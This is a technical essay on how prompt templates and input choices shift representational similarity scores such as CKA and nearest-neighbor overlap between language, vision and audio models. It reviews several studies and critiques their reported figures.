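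One reason for this dependence came out of Re-Align (2026), a community challenge at the machine-learning conference ICLR in which participants had to find either the 20 vision models that agree most or the 1,000 images on which vision models disagree most. According to *Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026), which describes winning entries in both tracks, CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images, and agreement about categories dominates whenever the images span many categories. *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* explains that when a set includes dogs, cars and furniture, the table of inner products has blocks of high values where images share a category. Centering does not remove these blocks, and all competent classifiers agree on them.

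An idealized case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two models represent the relations between categories identically, but their representations of the relations between items within a category have nothing in common. Each model's table of inner products is the sum of a shared part and a part unique to that model. If the shared part has three times the norm of each unique part, and all the parts are orthogonal, CKA is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If all the images come from one category, the shared part is zero and CKA falls to 0, although neither model has changed. The winning entry did roughly this by using only images of dog breeds.

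*Dogs aren’t Cars* also reports that the models with the highest CKA had the lowest capacity, so high similarity need not indicate a better model. The paper suggests that this is because a small model can represent little beyond the categories.

The choice of prompt might affect the CKA between language models as the choice of images does here. Asking whether a text is about a dog or a car could push the two categories apart in both models and raise their CKA, while asking about the breed could lower it. This is an inference from the mechanism, since the challenge involved no text.

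Measured similarity depends on the inputs in language models too. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied mid-training, a phase between pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses higher-quality data, here mostly for math, code and science. They ran the same 200 texts from each input set through each model before and after this phase, and computed CKA on hidden states averaged over tokens. For the final layer of Granite-3.3, the CKA between the two versions was about 0.89 on Wikipedia and on general web text but only 0.63 on the math dataset GSM8K. For Nemotron-H, it was about 0.93 on Wikipedia and 0.75 on GSM8K. With Wikipedia alone, mid-training would have appeared to change these models rather little.

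The direction of the effect varied. LLaMA-3.1's lowest score at any layer was 0.71 on web text, against 0.78 on GSM8K. When Runwal and colleagues compared the mid-trained models with the same models after reinforcement learning, CKA stayed above 0.998 on all three input sets, so the choice of inputs made almost no difference where the representations had hardly changed. GSM8K and Wikipedia differ in form as well as subject, since math problems end in a question and encyclopedia passages usually don't. Format could explain some of the gap, but this experiment can't show how much.

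Inputs can also lower a score simply by being uninformative. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* splits the CKA between an image model and a text model into three factors:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{observed}}=\mathrm{CKA}^{*}\times A_x\times A_y$$

CKA* is the agreement between the two models' average representations of each scene. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how reliably a single image or caption represents the scene. If both are 0.7, two models that agree perfectly will score 0.49. This fits another result from Huh and colleagues, who had a language model summarize detailed image descriptions at several lengths. The language models aligned better with the vision models when the captions were longer.

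One could treat templates the same way, as imperfect views of one input, and average over them, much as Huh and colleagues did with their color sentences. But the formula requires the accidental variation in one model to be unrelated to that in the other. The same template may well affect two language models in similar ways, and the score would then include similarity due to the template.

### Why so few have tested it

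Similarity studies seldom test their choice of prompts, despite growing interest in representational similarity. ICLR's *Representational Alignment (Re⁴-Align)* (2026) reports that the workshop's organizers counted 688 submissions on representational alignment to the 2026 conference, up from 443 in 2025 and 303 in 2024. These cover neuroscience and cognitive science as well as machine learning.

A likelier reason is that the methods grew up around models that have no prompt. Klabunde and colleagues state that earlier comparison methods often focused on models that do not process sequences. An image classifier receives only an image, so there is no wrapper to vary, and the same was true of the 2026 challenge. It is a plausible inference that researchers then carried the habit of not varying the wrapper over to language models.

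Researchers have also looked for the causes of similarity mainly in training. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of image models and small language models on overlapping data or overlapping tasks, and found that both kinds of overlap were associated with higher similarity. The other causes they discuss from earlier work include model size, training objective and starting weights. Researchers focused on training probably saw the prompt as a detail to hold fixed. This is also an inference, but it is supported by how they treated input sets. Li and colleagues tested their models on several datasets, and Potter and colleagues used four input sets, because similarity does not transfer uniformly between datasets. Both cite Ciernik and colleagues. There was no comparably well-known result about templates to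 give researchers a reason to vary those too.

Klabunde and colleagues chose measures that ignore certain differences between models, such as rotations, because those differences can be arbitrary. These measures do not remove the effect of a prompt that stretches some directions more than others, as in the toy example with four reviews. Some researchers may have left their choice of prompt untested because they expected the measures to remove its effect, although none of these studies gives that as a reason.

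Access to weights probably explains why the study of outputs came first. Anyone can send a commercial model 30 versions of a prompt and score the answers, but hidden states usually require a model whose weights are open. This explanation is also an inference, and it doesn't explain why a researcher who already has the hidden states of 23 open models would not collect them again with a second template.

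Similarly, the computation required can explain why nobody has run a huge grid of templates, but hardly why small tests are rare. The four input sets of Potter and colleagues contain 4,136 texts, which means about 95,000 runs for 23 models. Ten templates would raise that to about 950,000. If the two models in a pair could also have different templates, each pair would need 100 comparisons instead of one. But adding a second template and using it for both models only doubles the work.

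The technical obstacle described in the literature is that tokens fail to line up. Klabunde and colleagues raise this problem for models with different tokenizers. They don't extend it to prompt templates, but it applies there too. One prompt may end in a colon and another in a role marker, so "the last token" refers to something different in each, and an average over all tokens includes different words.

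Another, simpler reason may be that a bad prompt is hard to detect from a similarity score. Benchmarks have an answer key, so a bad prompt often shows up at once in the score. Nobody knows what the CKA between two models should be, so a score that depends heavily on the template looks just as good as one that doesn't. Klabunde and colleagues mention a related difficulty with similarity measures that have no clear upper bound. When such a measure gives uniform scores, it is hard to know whether the models are all alike or all different.

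Since 2025, more researchers have begun to compare a single model's hidden states under different prompts. This comparison needs only one set of weights and one tokenizer, whereas testing how prompt format affects similarity between models requires at least two models under at least two formats. Few cross-model tests exist. The most direct is a robustness check that covered fourteen models and three prompt formats.

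## A test of three prompt formats across fourteen models

This test is in an appendix to *Convergence Without Understanding*, in which Usama and Chang (2026) conclude that language models that represent problems alike mostly don't reason alike. To check that this conclusion didn't depend on the wording of their prompts, they repeated part of the analysis with two other formats. Prompt format was a side issue for them, and they describe the outcome in two sentences.

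### Models, problems and scores

The study's main experiment compared fourteen instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which make 91 pairs. Each model received the same 800 problems, 200 from each of four benchmarks covering math, science, commonsense and truthfulness. Usama and Chang recorded the hidden states of the last input token, just before the model began to answer, and computed CKA for each pair of models. They also recorded which problems each model answered correctly.

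They then sorted the problems by how many models had solved them. The "hard" group contains the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and the "easy" group contains the 224 that at least ten solved. The hard group includes 24 problems that no model solved, and the easy group includes only 5 that all fourteen solved.

Average CKA was 0.897 on the hard problems and 0.830 on the easy ones, a difference of 0.067. Usama and Chang call this the difficulty inversion, because one might expect models to be most alike on problems they all get right. The difference was absent in early layers and peaked at 0.189 near the output. Similarity was higher on the hard problems in science, commonsense and truthfulness, but higher on the easy ones in math.

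Their explanation is that on hard problems attention spreads over the whole text, so all the models mix the same information in much the same way, while on easy problems each model focuses on particular tokens in its own way. In the six models they tested, attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.48 in size. They think math is an exception because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic. Answer format could also contribute, since the math problems (from GSM8K) ask for a number, while science and commonsense benchmarks usually offer a choice of answers.

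The second result is much larger. CKA averaged 0.875 in what Usama and Chang call pre-decision layers and 0.274 in post-decision layers, and the difference exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. They call this the generation gap, although both groups of layers belong to the same pass over the prompt, before the model has written anything. In another analysis they report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers". Both figures can be right only if the low scores come from a few layers near the output, which is consistent with their description of the change as concentrated in a narrow band.

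A third result is that a probe that predicts from one model's hidden states whether its answer will be right also worked on other models, with 66% accuracy. This is slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions associated with correctness changed only 1.5% of the models' answers, or 5.5% in a follow-up with more problems. The reported prompt check covers the first two results but not this one.

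### What "below 4%" could mean

The three formats were a direct zero-shot prompt, a zero-shot prompt with a chain-of-thought instruction, and a prompt with three worked examples. No two of them differ only in layout, so the test provides no evidence about the effects of separators, spacing or chat templates.

The hard-easy difference appeared in the same direction under all three formats, "with standard deviation across formats below 4%". This consistency is informative because the formats differ substantially, and a difference of 0.067 is small enough that changing the format could have reversed it.

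Usama and Chang don't state what the 4% is a percentage of, so it is unclear how much the size of the difference varied. For each of two possible readings, the table shows three hard-easy differences that would fit, assuming an average of 0.067.

| Reading of "4%" | Standard deviation | Differences under three formats that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 on the CKA scale | 0.040 | 0.027, 0.067, 0.107 |
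| 4% of the difference itself | 0.003 | 0.064, 0.067, 0.070 |

On the first reading, the difference could be four times as large under one format as under another, but on the second, the format would hardly matter. If they meant 4% of the CKA scores, the standard deviation would be about 0.035, which is close to the first reading. They also report a "CKA variance below 0.008" in their check on sample size. A variance of 0.008 is a standard deviation of 0.09, more than the whole hard-easy difference, so they probably meant a standard deviation there too.

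At best, the check shows that the difference between the scores on hard and easy problems is stable, but the scores themselves could still have changed. If worked examples lowered CKA from 0.897 to 0.697 on hard problems and from 0.830 to 0.630 on easy ones, the difference would be the same. Usama and Chang do not report the scores for each format, so their check does not show whether two models look more alike under one prompt than under another.

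Those scores would also have tested their explanation that diffuse attention makes models look alike. If it does, adding worked examples might raise CKA on all problems, since attention would have many more tokens to spread over.

The ranking of the 91 pairs is also missing. An average can stay the same while the most similar pair under one format becomes one of the least similar under another. The ranking matters to anyone who uses CKA to find which models resemble each other, and there is little reason to assume it is stable across formats. When Usama and Chang replaced linear CKA with a nonlinear version and kept the prompt the same, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.68.

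### Hard for whom?

Which problems count as hard or easy also depends on the prompt, since a model can miss a question because of the format or the scoring.

Some results suggest that this happened. In the study, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 55.0% of the problems and the larger Qwen2.5-7B only 49.4%. In the developer's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the larger model scores higher on every test listed for both. Phi-3.5-Mini solved 36.4% of the 800 problems, while Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) lists a score of 65.6 for it on TruthfulQA. These comparisons are rough because the tests and scoring methods differ. Still, it is odd for a model to score lower than one from the same family about a fifth of its size, and the prompt or the method of reading answers is a likely cause.

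Usama and Chang do not state in the appendix whether they sorted the problems again for each format. If they did, each of the three hard-easy differences comes from a different set of problems. If they kept the original groups, "hard" means hard under the original prompt, and some of those problems may have been easy with worked examples. Sorting again tests whether models are generally more alike on whatever they find hard. Keeping the original groups isolates the effect of the prompt on hidden states, which is more useful for studying representational similarity.

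### The smaller gap under chain-of-thought

Under the chain-of-thought instruction, the gap between earlier and later layers fell from 0.60 to 0.52. This is the only figure in the check that shows how much a prompt changed a measure of similarity between models. The drop of 0.08 is larger than the hard-easy difference of 0.067. Most of the gap remains, so the second result still holds, but the effect of a prompt can be as large as the effects that researchers want to interpret.

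The paper reports the new gap but not the two scores it was calculated from. If the score for the earlier layers stayed at 0.875, the score for the later layers rose from 0.27 to about 0.35. The gap could also have narrowed because the models became less alike in the earlier layers.

Usama and Chang suggest that chain-of-thought prompting may lead to "more structured output generation that is less model-specific". Taken literally, this can't explain the similarity they measured, because they read the hidden states at the last input token, before the model had generated any output.

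A more charitable explanation is that the models were already preparing a structured answer. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of preparation in eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Small probes trained on the hidden states of the prompt could predict features of the answer, such as its length, the number of reasoning steps, and which option the model would choose after writing an explanation. So a hidden state at the end of the prompt can carry information about the structure of an unwritten answer.

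However, Dong and colleagues could predict length and number of steps best from the middle layers and less well from the final ones. The low scores in the generation gap seem to come from layers near the output, so this kind of planning may not explain much of the change there.

A simpler possible explanation is that the formats differ in what the model must predict from the last token's state. With a direct prompt, it must predict the first token of the answer, and the models often disagree about the answer. With a chain-of-thought instruction, it only has to begin an explanation, so disagreement about the answer should affect the state less. The last token itself may also differ, such as the period after "step by step" instead of the colon after "Answer". Ending all three formats with the same words would at least remove this second difference. The check reports only the size of the gap,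 so it doesn't directly support either explanation.

### Other checks and some numbers that don't fit

The difficulty inversion also appeared in checks that did not change the prompt. It persisted when Usama and Chang added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters; CKA was 0.901 on hard problems and 0.839 on easy ones. It was stable in random subsets of at least 100 problems per benchmark. SVCCA, which matches up the main directions of variation in two representations, gave 0.847 on hard problems and 0.793 on easy ones.

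Usama and Chang also tested four base models. CKA was 0.962 on problems that none of the four solved and 0.827 on problems that all four solved. The difference is 0.135, but they report 0.117. They may have used wider groups, since the average for the two hardest of their five groups differs from the average for the two easiest by 0.118. Both 0.135 and 0.117 are well above the 0.067 for instruction-tuned models, so the conclusion holds even if 0.117 is an error.

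Usama and Chang report a mutual nearest-neighbor overlap of 0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones, but they label both numbers k = 5 in one place and k = 10 in another. It is very unlikely that both labels are right. Gröger and colleagues prove that the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs, so for 201 problems it is 0.025 at k = 5 and 0.05 at k = 10. The real agreement would normally change with k as well.

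This matters because they use neighbor overlap to guard against CKA scores that are high by chance, which is a risk here because each group has only about 200 problems while the hidden states have thousands of entries. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two unrelated sets of 200 random vectors with 8,192 entries each and found a CKA of 0.976 between them. A debiased version of CKA, which removes the contribution of each input's similarity to itself, reduced the score to 0.001.

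The size of the two groups can't explain the hard-easy difference, though. For random vectors of this kind with n rows and d columns, the expected CKA is about

$$\frac{d}{d+n}$$

which also gives 0.976 for the example of Tang and colleagues. Going from 224 easy problems to 201 hard ones raises this by less than 0.03, whatever the width. But if real hidden states spread over more directions on hard problems, chance would raise the CKA for those problems by a larger amount. Neighbor overlap is much less exposed to this, and it shows a similar difference of 0.061. So the difficulty inversion is probably not just an artifact of CKA, provided that the overlap figures are correct apart from their label.

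There are also two smaller errors in the description of the models. Usama and Chang list 40 layers for Qwen2.5-14B, but 48 in their later study of system prompts, *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026). They also say the inversion holds across three orders of magnitude in model size, although 72 billion parameters is only 48 times 1.5 billion. None of these errors overturns a finding, but they make it harder to trust a prompt check with so few published numbers.

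### Untrained models that look more alike than trained ones

As a baseline, Usama and Chang also ran the 800 problems through models with random weights. The average CKA between these models was 0.864, compared with 0.612 between the trained ones. They conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture and that training makes them less similar.

The average of 0.612 looks inconsistent with the scores of 0.830 and 0.897 for trained models on easy and hard problems. The most likely reason is that the averages cover different layers, since the score depends so much on depth. It is harder to reconcile the paper's results with its statement that learned convergence beyond this architectural baseline is "substantially smaller" than raw CKA suggests. The trained models score 0.25 below the baseline on average, so the results show no average convergence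 beyond it.

Other studies have found different patterns. Tang and colleagues used debiased CKA to compare the last-token states of seven models on 200 TruthfulQA questions. The trained models averaged 0.69, and the same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5, which has a different architecture, on a small set of concept pairs. The untrained models had much higher CKA than the trained ones, as in Usama and Chang's study, but lower neighbor overlap.

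| Study | Inputs | Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang | 800 problems from four benchmarks | CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
| Usama and Chang | the same | neighbor overlap | 0.435 | 0.592 |
| Tang and colleagues | 200 TruthfulQA questions | debiased CKA | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | 24 concept pairs | CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | the same | neighbor overlap | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

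Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal in CKA to a few dimensions with very large activations, which dominate the score more in trained models than in untrained ones. Chance probably contributes too, because random weights tend to spread the hidden states over more directions. These two effects could explain much of Usama and Chang's CKA result, but not their neighbor overlap of 0.592 between untrained models. With 800 problems, chance would give only about 0.01, so the untrained models did place many of the same problems close together.

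The form of the inputs may be the reason. An untrained model combines the vectors of its input words without regard to meaning, so texts that share words or have similar lengths tend to get similar hidden states in any such model. The four benchmarks differ in wording, length and layout, and any fixed text in their templates would add to the differences. CKA could then mostly reflect that the models group texts by benchmark, as it mostly reflected agreement on image categories in *Dogs aren’t Cars*. Tang and colleagues used only one benchmark, and their untrained models scored much lower, although the debiasing may explain part of the difference.

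If two models' representations matched only in how they grouped problems by benchmark, the neighbor overlap at k = 10 would be about 0.05. The measured overlap is higher, so the representations must also have matched on finer features within each benchmark, such as length and shared words. Running the untrained models on one benchmark at a time, with and without its template, would show how much of the baseline comes from the architecture and how much from the form of the text.

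The prompt may also explain another baseline, the CKA of 0.000 that Usama and Chang found between models at the embedding layer, where each token has only its initial vector. They attributed this result to the models' different tokenizers, but they used only the last input token's vector. If every prompt ends with the same token, such as a colon or the end of a role marker, that vector is identical for all 800 problems, and centering turns the matrix into zeros. CKA is then undefined, but software that guards against division by zero will typically return 0, whichever tokenizers the models use.

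## Asking a text model to imagine seeing or hearing

The fourteen-model check left open whether a prompt can raise or lower the similarity between two models. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) tested directly whether a prompt could increase the similarity between a language model and a vision or audio model. They asked a text-only model to imagine seeing or hearing what a caption describes, then compared its hidden states with those of a separate model that had processed the matching image or sound. Isola and Cheung had also worked on the paper that proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

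### One prompted model and one fixed model

The language models were six versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The vision model, DINOv2-Base, was trained only on images, and the sound model, BEATs, only on recordings. For images, Wang and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia captions, as Huh and colleagues had done, and 1,024 summaries of very detailed image descriptions. For sounds, they used 975 captioned clips from AudioCaps and 975 from Clotho.

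Each caption followed one of three prompts. The "see" and "hear" prompts asked the model to imagine seeing or hearing what the caption described, and the no-cue prompt mentioned neither sense. The experiment varied the instruction and not the layout, so it provides no evidence about the effect of layout.

DINOv2 and BEATs receive no prompt, so any change in the score comes from the language model. This is like the case in the toy example where only one model reacts. If two language models received the same cue, the representations of both could change. This design can't show whether they would become more or less alike.

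The score is mutual nearest-neighbor overlap with k = 10. A rise of 0.01 means the two models share one more neighbor for every ten captions.

The no-cue prompt was already somewhat visual, so it was not quite a neutral baseline for the "see" prompt. When Wang and colleagues compared each language model's own representations under the three prompts, the no-cue representation was closer to "see" than to "hear" at most model sizes, even for captions of sounds. The no-cue prompt seems to have contained the word "imagine", since some of Qwen3's answers began with a statement that the user wanted it to imagine a scene. But that word alone doesn't explain the visual leaning, which remained when the researchers replaced "imagine" with "describe".

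### Reading a caption and writing about it

Wang and colleagues turned each caption into a vector in two ways. Both average the hidden states over all L layers and over a set S of tokens:

$$z(c)=\frac{1}{L\,|S|}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i\in S}h_i^{(\ell)}$$

For the single-pass representation, S contains the tokens of the prompt and the caption, and the model generates no text. For the generated representation, the model continues the text, usually for 128 tokens, and S contains the tokens it generates. Averaging over layers avoids having to choose a single layer. The researchers also checked the layers separately and found that the cues had similar effects throughout the model.

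Generating text increased the overlap even without a cue. Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier studies, which used single passes, underestimated how similar language models are to vision models.

In the single pass, adding a sensory cue lowered the overlap compared with the no-cue prompt. After Qwen3-32B had written 128 tokens, however, the "see" prompt raised its overlap with DINOv2 and lowered its overlap with BEATs, while the "hear" prompt did the reverse.

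The single pass tests the prompt more cleanly, because the model reads the same caption every time and writes nothing. But the drop may come partly from the averaging. As the formula is written, S includes the instruction's tokens, so the representation depends on caption length. A 12-token instruction makes up 60% of the average for an 8-token caption but 17% for a 60-token caption. A longer instruction strengthens this dependence, and the sensory prompts are presumably longer than the no-cue one. Averaging over the caption's tokens alone would show how much of the drop remains.

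One example caption describes nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice served in an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote mostly about the countries where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbors were a Thai dish, a lizard from Sri Lanka and a Korean–Chinese cultural center. With the "see" prompt, the model wrote about rice, omelette, shrimp and vegetables, and the nearest neighbors were other foods, which were also close by in DINOv2's representations.

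The "see" prompt can also backfire by leading the model off topic. One caption described the flag of a Czech village but was missing some letters from the village's name. The model speculated about the spelling, and the caption's neighbors shifted from flags and coats of arms to unrelated places. For a map of Mars labeled "Suess", the model wrote about Narnia and Dr. Seuss.

### Longer answers and larger models

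In answers of 32 or 64 tokens, the model often did little more than restate the request. Overlap rose as answers lengthened to 256 tokens, but could fall again at 512. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model drifting off the subject.

At 256 tokens, Qwen3-32B overlapped more with both the vision model and the sound model when given either cue than when given none. The "hear" prompt had lowered similarity to DINOv2 at 128 tokens but raised it at 256. The researchers suggest that sounds such as barking also imply something visible. Either cue might also make the model describe a concrete scene, and concrete descriptions might raise similarity to both models. In that case, only part of the gain would be specific to the sense named in the prompt.

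Larger models had higher overlap under the matching cue, and the cues separated their representations more clearly. To measure the separation, Wang and colleagues drew a line from the average "hear" vector to the average "see" vector and projected every caption's vectors onto it. They then divided the distance between the two group averages by the spread within the groups.

| Captions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
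|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia images | 1.95 | 2.13 | 2.34 | 2.65 |
| AudioCaps | 3.14 | 3.10 | 4.11 | 4.52 |

These numbers are not evidence that the neighbors changed, because shifting every vector in one group by the same amount would separate the two groups just as well and leave the neighbors within each group the same. The probe for prompt formats has the same limitation. The researchers also seem to have fitted the line to the same vectors they then projected onto it, which exaggerates the separation somewhat.

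The main pattern also appeared with language models other than Qwen3 (Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4) and with several other vision and sound models. Overlap was highest for sensory models that were also trained on captions, such as CLIP.

### The prompt or the words it produces?

After generation, the compared representations no longer come from the same text. The vector for nasi goreng averages over words about countries under one prompt and over words about shrimp and omelette under the other. The prompt may have changed how the model represents the caption, or it may only have changed what the model wrote. Wang and colleagues do not see this as a flaw, because they define the generated representation to include the model's own words. But it limits what the experiment can show about prompt format, since the cue has in effect replaced the set of input texts.

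In the first of several controls on the words, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B rewrite its own 256-token answers without sensory words, while keeping the events. Overlap with both the vision and the sound model dropped significantly, so the gain depends on what the text contains. Their example suggests that the rewriting removed more than sensory language, although they say it preserved the meaning. A batter, a catcher and an umpire became "three individuals", and the catcher's helmet and knee pads became "protective equipment". Losing that information could lower the overlap by itself.

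The second control tested whether visual words raise the score even when they don't fit the image. The researchers added ten random visual attributes, drawn from a list of 45,092, to each caption. The overlap with the vision model fell, and it fell further when the ten attributes replaced the caption. This rules out that possibility. However, random words that differ from caption to caption are almost certain to change which captions are neighbors, so the control was easy to pass. It also doesn't test plausible details that the model invents, such as a dark shell for a beetle whose color the caption never mentions.

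In a third, more informative experiment, the researchers had the model rewrite its "see" answers in terms of sound and its "hear" answers in terms of sight. Text that began as a visual description became more similar to the sound model and less similar to the vision model, and vice versa. This suggests that the final text matters more than the original cue. But the rewriting instruction also named a sense, so the prompt and the text again changed together.

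"Imagine what it would be like to see" produced much higher overlap than "they imagined seeing", which has nearly the same words but gives no command. Wang and colleagues infer that the models are following an instruction and not just reacting to the word "see". The overall pattern held across the ten verbs they tried, but the scores varied with the verb, and "describe" could produce higher overlap than "imagine".

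None of these controls separates the effect of the instruction from the effect of the text the model writes in response. That would require having the model read the text written under "see" after the no-cue prompt, and the text written under no cue after the "see" prompt. If the overlap depended only on which text the model read, then the instruction would affect it only by changing what the model writes. The single-pass result suggests this, since the cues did not increase the overlap when the model wrote nothing.

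Better text can greatly increase the similarity between language models and vision models without any change of prompt. Koepke and colleagues replaced the captions of the 1,024 Wikipedia images with descriptions that Google's Gemini generated from the images. As the descriptions got longer, a chance-corrected CKA between the two kinds of model rose from 0.66 to 0.82, leveling off at about 250 words. Wang and colleagues' language models had no access to the images, so the missing details had to come from general knowledge. This may be one reason why larger models benefited more.

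A later test found no benefit from the visual cue. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) gave four language models 161 object class names, after either "Imagine what it would look like to see" or "Tell me about". They averaged each model's representations over 128 generated tokens, as Wang and colleagues had, and compared them with those of 19 vision models trained to classify images. The visual wording changed the neighbor overlap by −0.012, with an interval from −0.033 to 0.008.

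The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. A model asked about elephants will probably mention their trunks and size even without being asked to imagine seeing one, whereas a Wikipedia caption can lead it to discuss geography or history. Image classifiers also learn to separate categories, so details of appearance may affect their nearest neighbors less than they affect DINOv2's. Still, the new result makes it doubtful that asking a model to imagine seeing something generally makes its representations more similar to those of vision models.

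### A small gain in answering questions

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the visual cue helps a language model answer questions about images it cannot see. A small vision-language model captioned the images in MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, and Qwen3-14B answered from the captions alone. Telling it to imagine what the caption looks like raised its accuracy on the 2,334 questions from 64.78% to 67.14%, a gain of 55 correct answers. Accuracy did not improve on some of the reasoning tasks, such as arithmetic and translation.

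The researchers report that the gain is statistically significant, but they compared only one neutral wording with one visual wording. Su and colleagues found much larger differences from changing a single separator. In the published example, the visual cue helped bring out knowledge of art history, which is not a clear case of visual imagination. The question was whether a winter scene with skaters exists as a painting. With the neutral prompt, the model answered no because the caption didn't mention a painting. With the visual prompt, it recalled Hendrick Avercamp, a Dutch painter known for such scenes, and answered yes.

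### Ten neighbors out of a thousand

All these overlap scores depend on k and on the number of items. Koepke and colleagues, who used the same vision model as Wang and colleagues (DINOv2), found that overlap dropped with 15 million candidates. The table adds their results for k = 1 and the overlap expected by chance.

| Candidates | k | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
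| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.01 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00000007 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |

The overlap at 15 million candidates is tiny but thousands of times higher than chance, so the two models share some structure. With more candidates, the score tests finer distinctions. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are the closest 1% of the set, and two models can agree on many of them by recognizing the same broad categories. The ten nearest out of 15 million are all very similar to the original item, and the vision model's neighbors may be cars in the same pose while the language model's are cars of the same make. When Koepke and colleagues increased k with the size of the set to keep it at 1% of the candidates, the overlap stayed stable.

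Wang and colleagues' input sets have 975 or 1,024 items, so their scores measure agreement on broad categories. The prompts can still be compared, since each was tested with the same k and number of items, but a rise in overlap does not show agreement on finer distinctions. In the nasi goreng example, the cue moved a food closer to other foods, which does not show that it would also help the model find the most similar-looking plate of rice among thousands.

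The effect of a cue could disappear in a larger set. Koepke and colleagues found that more capable language models overlapped more with DINOv2 among 1,024 items, but not among a million candidates with k = 10. The trend returned when k was 1% of the set. The advantage of larger models under sensory cues might depend on k in the same way.

Testing this at full scale would take a lot of compute, because the model has to write about every candidate as well as every query. At 128 tokens each, a million captions require 128 million generated tokens for each prompt and model, compared with about 131,000 for the original set. A smaller test could use a thousand captions from a single category, such as food, so that recognizing the category no longer helps.

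Comparing the size of the cue's effect with overlap scores from studies that used a different k or number of items also makes little sense. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) makes the same point about neighbor overlap in general. Murphy and Brostow's 161 class names, for example, are a much smaller set than Wang and colleagues' captions, so a change of 0.01 need not mean the same thing in both.

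The number of items matters much less when both models have the same modality. When Koepke and colleagues compared the OpenLlama language models with 3 and 13 billion parameters, the overlap at k = 1 stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 as the set grew to a million items. Those two models belong to one family, but even a pair of vision models from different families lost at most half of its overlap. A prompt experiment on pairs of language models could therefore use about a thousand texts without the score depending much on that number.

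The mix of items would still affect the measured overlap. With one image from each category, the overlap between pairs of vision models at k = 10 ranged from 0.48 to 0.68. With twenty images from each, every model could fill its list of ten with images from the right category, and the range rose to 0.73–0.82. Prompts that fall into obvious groups, such as several benchmarks with different templates, could raise the overlap between language models for the same reason.

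## Twenty system prompts in seventeen models

The sensory cues in the last experiment seemed to work mainly through the text the model went on to write. A prompt can also change how a model represents text it only reads. One kind of prompt is a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's text to set the model's role or manner. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang, who also ran the fourteen-model check, measured how 20 system prompts changed these representations in 17 instruction-tuned models. They compared each model only with itself, so their results don't show whether two models' representations change together.

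### Counting the layers that change

The models come from eight families and have 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Usama and Chang gave each model 100 general queries, once without a system prompt and once after each of the 20 system prompts. At every layer, they computed the CKA between a query's hidden states with and without the system prompt, then averaged over the queries. Their main outcome, which they call penetration depth, is the share of layers where the average CKA falls below 0.95.

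This share ranged from 3.6% (1 of 28 layers) in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% (22 of 32) in OLMo-2-7B. Model size explains little of the range, as the table shows. The 8-billion-parameter model in the Llama row is Nemotron-Nano, which belongs to the Llama 3.1 family.

| Family | Share of layers with CKA below 0.95, by model size |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.6% (1.5B), 13.9% (3B), 17.9% (7B), 18.8% (14B), 19.4% (32B), 20.1% (72B) |
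| Llama 3 | 35.7% (3B), 59.4% (8B), 64.2% (70B) |
| Gemma 2 | 46.2% (2B), 45.2% (9B) |
| InternLM 2.5 | 31.2% (7B) |
| Mistral | 50.0% (7B) |
| OLMo 2 | 68.8% (7B) |

Usama and Chang describe a model's overall figure as an average over the 20 prompts. But for each of the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the figure corresponds to a whole number of layers, which an average of 20 shares would rarely do. They probably averaged the CKA scores over prompts first and then counted the changed layers. With this method, a layer can count as changed even if most prompts don't affect it. For example, if 8 of the 20 prompts lower a layer's CKA to 0.85 and the other 12 leave it at 1, the average is 0.94 and the layer counts as changed. The figures for the three largest models don't correspond to whole numbers of layers, so they may not be strictly comparable with the rest.

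### Which prompts change the most

The 20 prompts fall into five categories of four. The next table gives the average share of changed layers for each category, which Usama and Chang report for the 14 smaller models.

| Category | Example | Mean share of layers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3% | 19.5 |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% | 14.2 |
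| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% | 24.5 |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety." | 7.3% | 9.2 |
| Minimal | "You are an AI." | 4.9% | 9.7 |

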